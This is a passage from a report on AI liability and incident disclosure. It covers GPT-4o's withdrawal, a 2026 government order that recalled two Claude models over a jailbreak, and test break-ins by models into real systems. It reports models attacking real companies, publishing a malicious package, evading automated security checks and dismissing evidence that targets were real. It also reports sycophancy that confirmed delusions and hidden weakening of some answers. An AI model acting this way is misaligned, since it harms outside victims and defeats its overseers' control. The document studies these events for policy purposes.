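The argument over free speech also continues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a lawyer who said people should be able to create works without fearing a jury's verdict over the behaviour of "a tiny fraction of the audience". This is a good reason to protect a novelist, who writes the same words for every reader. It applies less well to a chatbot, which writes each answer for one person who may already have described a crisis to it. Mary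 Anne Franks, a law professor, said that even if a chatbot's output is speech, the Constitution does not protect all speech. Some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

### The European Union's new rules

American courts are still considering whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and claimants in any country that misses the deadline will have to rely on that country's older rules until it does. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten months before the directive starts to apply, so the directive will not help the people the model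 may have injured.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could cover a user whose delusions needed treatment. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

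These rules would help with AI systems whose behaviour an investigator can't reproduce. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control, so OpenAI could not defend an update like the one in April 2025 by arguing that the original model was safe. It could still argue misuse, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. It might also argue that a harmful answer is information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product.

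The directive also differs from the American Rule 407, which generally stops claimants from using a later recall to prove a defect. A European court must consider a recall when judging whether a product was defective, although under the preamble a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect. A developer's lawyers could therefore have more reason to worry about a recall in Europe than in the United States, even though the directive was meant to protect consumers.

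### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, when it launched a new model, GPT-5. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some described losing a friend or partner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it was available again within days. Altman later said that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

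The Raine family sued less than three weeks after the removal. That same month, some users were pleading for the return of a model that two parents blamed for their son's death. Both groups may have been responding to the same quality, since a warm model that rarely disagrees can comfort a lonely person but also confirm a delusion.

OpenAI then tried a partial withdrawal that kept GPT-4o available but limited its use in the riskiest conversations. From September 2025, it sent some emotionally sensitive messages to a newer model even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some subscribers objected that they were not getting the model they had paid for.

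On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people wanted it, because users of the free version could not select it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. Users again campaigned to keep the model, under the slogan #keep4o, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

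In a 2026 paper, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the earlier protests. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, while others regarded it as a companion. Lai found that having no choice helped turn individual complaints into an organised protest. People who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't, so the study cannot show how common the distress was.

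Evidence from other chatbots suggests that a sudden change can hurt people. In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and that those who felt this way were more likely to mourn it. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down later that year, and their reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief. Grief is not a medical injury, and neither study measured whether losing a chatbot led to self-harm.

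The number of people at risk could still be large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate covered every model in the service, and many of these users would have coped with a change. But the users most attached to GPT-4o may also have been the ones its agreeableness could harm most, so both keeping the model and removing it carried risks for them.

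A clinician removing a Shield could at least examine the patient first, but OpenAI usually had no one to check on a user who reacted badly to the change.

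## The 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Robins kept selling the Shield after women died, whereas the government forced these models off the market without pointing to anyone they had harmed. Anthropic denied that the models had a serious fault.

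### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

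A "jailbreak" is a way to get past a model's safeguards through prompting, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden abilities. Outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic warned that preventing them completely was probably impossible.

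### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a more limited jailbreak. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns to the White House.

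The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, News Times (2026) reported, citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News.

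Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day, complaining that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick had warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger without explaining what about these models created it.

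Anthropic cut off existing users as well as new ones, so this was a recall, not only a suspension. The company used the word when it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. Robins had avoided the word in 1974, but Anthropic could use it more freely because the government had made the decision.

### Whether the model had a defect

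Anthropic made its fullest case in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. It had tested at least eight other models, and all could write the same exploit code. Several less capable models could also identify the same flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so withholding Fable 5 from China would not have kept this ability out of the country.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. In its first account, on 12 June, it described a few minor flaws that were already publicly known and did not mention the exploit code. But on 30 June it reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

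The government explained much less in public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions such a request.

The government could have made a better argument than any it published. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and Mythos 5's hacking abilities, so a gap in them was worrying even if the first people to find it got only routine answers. Wayne Crowder's beaker test was similar evidence, because it showed that fluid could get into the Shield's string when no one had yet shown that this made women ill. Anthropic replied that every public model has narrow jailbreaks, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. That conclusion goes too far, since a regulator could apply the standard only to models with unusually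 dangerous abilities behind their safeguards.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believed, users lost the model for 18 days and got back a slightly less useful one for little gain in safety.

The two sides had no agreed way to settle the question. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's results are right. Anthropic would start work on a fix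 immediately in the worst cases, but the proposal sets no score at which it would take a model offline.

### Why export control was an awkward tool

American law had no procedure for recalling an AI model, so the Commerce Department used one meant for exports. A 2018 law lets the department tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China.

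An exported chip leaves the country, but Fable 5 stays on a server and its users receive only its answers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review therefore questioned whether using a hosted model is an export at all. One possible reply is that an answer could itself contain controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention individual answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Anthropic complied with the order without first testing the question in court.

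The FDA had stretched the law in a similar way when it treated some devices as drugs, but it had to persuade the courts that it could. Under the 1976 device law, it also had to hold a hearing and make specific findings before ordering a repair or refund.

Lutnick did not have to do any of this. The AI publication Transformer complained in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the decision was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

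Anthropic also had no clear way to return the models to the market. It could apply for a licence, but no published rule explained what it would have to prove about the safeguards, and in practice it negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him citing "significant progress" and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards, which he did not describe. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the letter did not extend the exemption to Fable 5.

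Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5. This makes sense as export control, which is about who receives a product, because officials could check a short list of organisations. But it makes little sense as a recall, because the reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had always been more permissive.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak and promised officials earlier access to future models, quick warnings of serious jailbreaks and computing power for research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fix or the promises persuaded the government to restore Fable 5, so another developer would not know what it had to do to get its own model restored. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had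 worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", though an executive order of 2 June had described government review of new models as voluntary.

The *Just Security* essay on the recall traces the confusion partly to January 2025, when President Trump cancelled an order under which the Commerce Department would have collected developers' safety test results. The cancellation probably matters less than the essay implies, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials therefore had some information about the model but no published rule for acting on it.

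Allied governments complained that the order also cut them off from Mythos, which many were using to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Withdrawing a product as a precaution can create a danger if people use it for protection.

Anthropic accepted government recalls in principle and wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory independent testing. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, wrote that "One reaps what one sows" and blamed Amodei's warnings for the order.

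### The unpublished framework

In early August, the government reportedly finished a framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". There was already some evidence for this in June, when officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

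In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public can't check whether it includes any procedure for recalling a model after release. Even if it does, a secret procedure would not help customers judge whether a recalled model was dangerous or whether a restored one was safe.

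### The hidden limits on some requests

A separate complaint about Fable 5 began before the government's order. Many people believed Anthropic was secretly sending some requests to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) described it that way, but the original system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, described something different.

The complaint concerned requests for help building advanced AI models. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". It would answer the request itself, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answer was, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to another Fortune report (2026).

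This was arguably worse than secretly switching models. A researcher might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best Fable 5 could give and abandon a good idea. Anthropic would also be less likely to learn of its mistakes, because people whose harmless requests it had restricted would not know to complain. Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but in a 319-page document that few users would read.

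Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch. It said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that hidden limits had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the full explanation. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change on 11 June. In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would now answer these requests, and the user would see a notice. People had already complained that Anthropic was sending the requests to a weaker model, but it began doing so only with this change.

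### What happened to customers

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a few days earlier. The harm fell mainly on businesses that had already built on the new models. Four days after the shutdown, Shah (2026) wrote in *Ship It, Then Apologize* that Anthropic was processing refunds and that some companies needed a replacement within the week, but he gave no figures.

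Subscribers also lost part of an introductory offer. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost until 22 June. After the model returned, Anthropic included it for another week, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage allowance, and then charged extra. Some users complained within days that the model had got worse. The new classifier could explain part of this, because it sent more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8, but nobody has published measurements that would show whether it does.

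Nor has anyone published how many customers cancelled, how many refunds Anthropic paid, or how much people used Fable 5 before and after the shutdown. The model had been public for only three days, so there was hardly any earlier use to compare against. Later figures would also be hard to interpret, because on 30 July Anthropic began disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during security tests.

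Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to avoid the newest models or to consider open ones that they can own. If many customers switched to open models, an order meant to control a risky model would have moved them to ones that neither the developer nor the government can recall.

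## The 2026 test break-ins and what disclosure cost developers

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Claude, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a security test. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three other organisations. It announced this on 30 July, although the two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. By December the American consumer protection agency was investigating both companies, and the European Commission was preparing to do the same.

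Robins kept quiet about the Shield's string partly to avoid consequences like these. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Anthropic could have stayed silent, at least for a while, and its announcement probably brought some scrutiny that summer that it would otherwise have avoided.

### How the models reached real systems

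Developers test how well a new model can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs. They give it a simulated target to attack and switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The test is safe only if the model can't reach real computers.

OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software between them and the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this.

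Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of its test environment because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning.

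### Who found the break-ins

Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the break-ins, and developers then announced most of them fairly quickly.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI noticed on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
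| Claude, a fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in a second search after it found missing records in August | Anthropic, in September |
| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | July | The institute | The institute, on 4 August |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers | The researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify its owner. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the British tests, unlike the others, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models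 hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real systems during tests, Meta in August and Google in September. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after it noticed suspicious activity, and told the public a day later. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team noticed models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI told the public that its models were getting out eight weeks after the May observation. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded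 that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the models were doing. Information had stalled between departments at Robins in much the same way.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a set of records that included the January break-in. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic gave OpenAI's announcement as the reason for its review, so it might not have looked that summer otherwise.

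### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, six days after finding the first three incidents, Anthropic attributed them mainly to the faulty test set-up. It argued that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. As evidence, it cited Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its alignment assessment in September. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 test from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had dismissed evidence that did not suit the task and had acted recklessly. In July, Anthropic had called it encouraging that the unreleased model stopped. It now found that this may have been luck, because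 that model continued its attack in most reruns.

Anthropic's description of what happened to the three victims held up, and it had to change only its explanation of why it happened, though a company's lawyers could still cite the episode as a reason to wait before publishing anything. Anthropic made that correction voluntarily, whereas Cruise described the dragging in its written reports only after pressure from General Motors. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

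OpenAI had the opposite problem of explaining too little at first. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details. The company's technical report followed on 26 August.

### Subpoenas and investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

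On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic was presenting to investors that day, before selling shares to the public. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

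State governments acted sooner. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in, and the eight states suing over ChatGPT also cited the break-in.

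Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that European Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the office can demand information, examine a model directly and ask for its source code, and that companies face fines if they refuse or give incomplete answers.

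OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was preparing full investigations of both companies in early December, though these could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

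### Whether disclosure drew the scrutiny

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The events after July only partly support this.

The FTC's investigation began before OpenAI's announcement, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. If so, disclosure cannot have started it, though the break-ins gave the agency something specific to ask about. The European Commission's inquiry was also broad initially. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. Most of them had not announced any break-in.

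By December, however, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of only OpenAI and Anthropic. The attack on Hugging Face was serious enough to attract an investigation no matter how the public learned of it. Anthropic's break-ins were smaller, and officials would probably not have known about them in July if the company had said nothing. Its inclusion is therefore the best evidence that disclosure hurt a developer. But Meta had also admitted a break-in and was not named in the reported plans, so an admission did not automatically lead to an investigation.

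The American scrutiny of Anthropic is harder to interpret. The government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, before anyone knew of the break-ins, and the company told investors that it expected to keep receiving disproportionate attention. Some of the scrutiny that followed its July announcement may have come from that earlier conflict.

### Whether silence would have been safer

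The German wiki incident comes closest to testing what happens when a developer stays silent. OpenAI's agents took over a disused website and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. The company's leaders knew for weeks before it said anything publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. After outside researchers exposed the episode, OpenAI confirmed it, promised to publish rules for disclosing such events, and filed a report with the Commission. Nobody has shown that the incident caused measurable harm, and OpenAI was already under investigation by then, so it is impossible to isolate what further effect its silence had on the company.

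On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of them not publicly known. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited the report in asking a court for an order against OpenAI. A company's opponents can still learn what it withholds, and the company then can't control how they first hear of it.

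If being caught hiding a break-in would cost a company five times as much as announcing it, hiding it would be cheaper on average only when the chance of being caught was below 20%. Anthropic's chance was probably higher, because any of three outside organizations might have traced the attack. Irregular had copies of some records or could have reviewed its own, the public library had automatically removed the malicious package, and one of the systems that installed the package belonged to a security company. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so hiding a serious incident could have exposed it to claims that it misled investors.

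The factor of five is only an illustration, and a company might reasonably choose a lower one. Nobody can count the developers that successfully hid an incident. Robins's silence about the string helped it in court for several years. A manager who expects to leave within that time may find silence attractive even when it is bad for the company.

Disclosure also helped people who lost nothing by it. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, which let two organisations repair systems they did not know anyone had entered. A company that considers only its own interests will undervalue benefits to others, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting.

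### What the law required

By December 2026 California and the European Union had reporting rules in force, and New York's were due to start within weeks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
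| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that.

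The definition of a reportable event matters more. California and New York use the same four categories of "critical safety incident", as does a similar law that Illinois has passed. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

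Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face break-in met all the conditions of the fourth category. In July, nobody had shown that the models deceived OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena thought the greater risk of catastrophe would be the hardest condition to prove. The evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the models had evaded automated security checks at both companies. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, so Claude's break-ins probably fell outside the Californian law.

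These laws therefore require reports mainly after harm that officials would hear about anyway. Arnold and Llerena also objected that a developer may have to investigate an event thoroughly before it can tell whether it has to report it, although a report is meant to start such an investigation. A required report needs little more than a date and a short description.

### The European rules and the research exemption

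The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. A voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within ten and other serious harm within 15. The German wiki case fits none of these categories well, because nobody stole anything or suffered an obvious injury. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether the company was late.

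A larger gap is the Act's research exemption, which covers testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. An unreleased model carried out most of the break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the exemption is a weaker defence for a released model.

The European Commission may not need to rely on the reporting duty. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk properly. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. If this argument succeeds, a company could be fined over an event it had no duty to report, which would give its lawyers another reason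 to advise against disclosing it.

### Confidentiality and federal law

California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. Officials may still share the reports with other state agencies and the federal government. European officials must also protect confidential information. A claimant can still demand the underlying documents in a lawsuit, which is how the public learned what Robins knew.

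In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. The state reporting laws were still standing a year later, when Arnold and Llerena analysed them. California's law lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, so companies would not have to report twice.

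The federal government has also begun asking for reports. In October 2026 a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and announced that the whole industry must notify it of incidents immediately, which is stricter than any deadline in the state laws. But a company would be reporting to a group whose co-chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also runs the FTC and had just subpoenaed two of its competitors, so it has a strong reason to report as little as possible.

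### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

The belief that openness leads to lawsuits is old in medicine, and some hospitals have tested it. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients when its care had injured them. It investigated each case, apologised and offered money if the care had been unreasonable, and defended itself in court if the care had been reasonable.

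In a 2010 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospital also resolved claims faster, and its total liability costs fell by more than half.

This was surprising because most patients injured by medical care never sue, so telling them about a mistake could produce many new claims. David Studdert and colleagues had predicted in 2007 that it probably would. Judge Lord had suspected that Robins feared the same outcome.

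However, the Michigan study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across the state towards the end of the period. Kachalia and colleagues later ran a better test, published in *Health Affairs* in 2018, which compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with comparable hospitals that did not. The rate of new claims and the cost of legal defence improved at some of the four, most other measures did not change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. The large savings in Michigan may therefore have had other causes, but neither study supported the fear that honesty would be ruinous.

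An earlier study of the Massachusetts programme, by Michelle Mello and colleagues, helps explain why it was affordable. About 91% of the cases did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment in those that did was $75,000. Only 5% of all cases led to a claim or lawsuit. State law also helped by preventing most apologies from being used as evidence in court and requiring patients to give six months' notice before suing.

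AI developers could copy part of this. A hospital speaks privately to a patient it knows, and Anthropic similarly contacted its victims three days before its public announcement. After OpenAI informed Hugging Face's chief executive and helped with the investigation, he said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". An outside group, rather than Hugging Face, filed the lawsuit over the break-in. One victim's friendly response is weak evidence, but it fits the hospitals' experience.

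The hospital studies are a poorer guide to public announcements, which also reach regulators, competitors and people with unrelated claims. They are also a poor guide to deaths blamed on chatbots. A hospital can usually decide whether its care was unreasonable by examining one patient's records, but OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the deaths. Offering money in every case could be very expensive if thousands of users might claim.

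Protection from lawsuits may not be enough to get incidents reported. American hospitals left thousands of device-related deaths unreported in the 1990s, even though claimants could not use their reports in court. Some hospitals did not know the rules or had nobody responsible for following them. Fear of liability discourages reporting, but removing that fear would not make a disorganised company notice its own incidents.

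### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation has a reporting system that promises not to punish people for admitting mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

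The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

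NASA has received more than two million reports, so the promise evidently gets people to write. It is harder to measure how much safer the promise has made flying, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also don't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a few companies that train the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual test could identify one of them. The FAA could also offer pilots a meaningful promise because it controlled the penalty they feared most. An AI developer has to worry about the FTC, the state attorneys general, the European Commission and private claimants, and none of them can promise immunity for the others.

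The aviation system also protects individual pilots rather than airlines. An AI equivalent would let an engineer report a problem without asking the company's lawyers. It could not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was closer to an accident than a near miss. It might have covered what an OpenAI team saw in late May, when models were already reaching the internet and there were more than six weeks left to stop them.

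## Whether one AI failure lowers trust in all AI

In experiments, people who read about one AI system's mistake expect other AI systems to make mistakes too, and they generalise less from a mistake made by a person. The effect is moderate, and researchers have mostly measured it within minutes of the reading. More Americans use chatbots each year, although those who expect AI to harm society far outnumber those who expect it to help. Nobody has yet shown that a single incident caused a lasting fall in overall AI use.

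### Judging one algorithm by another

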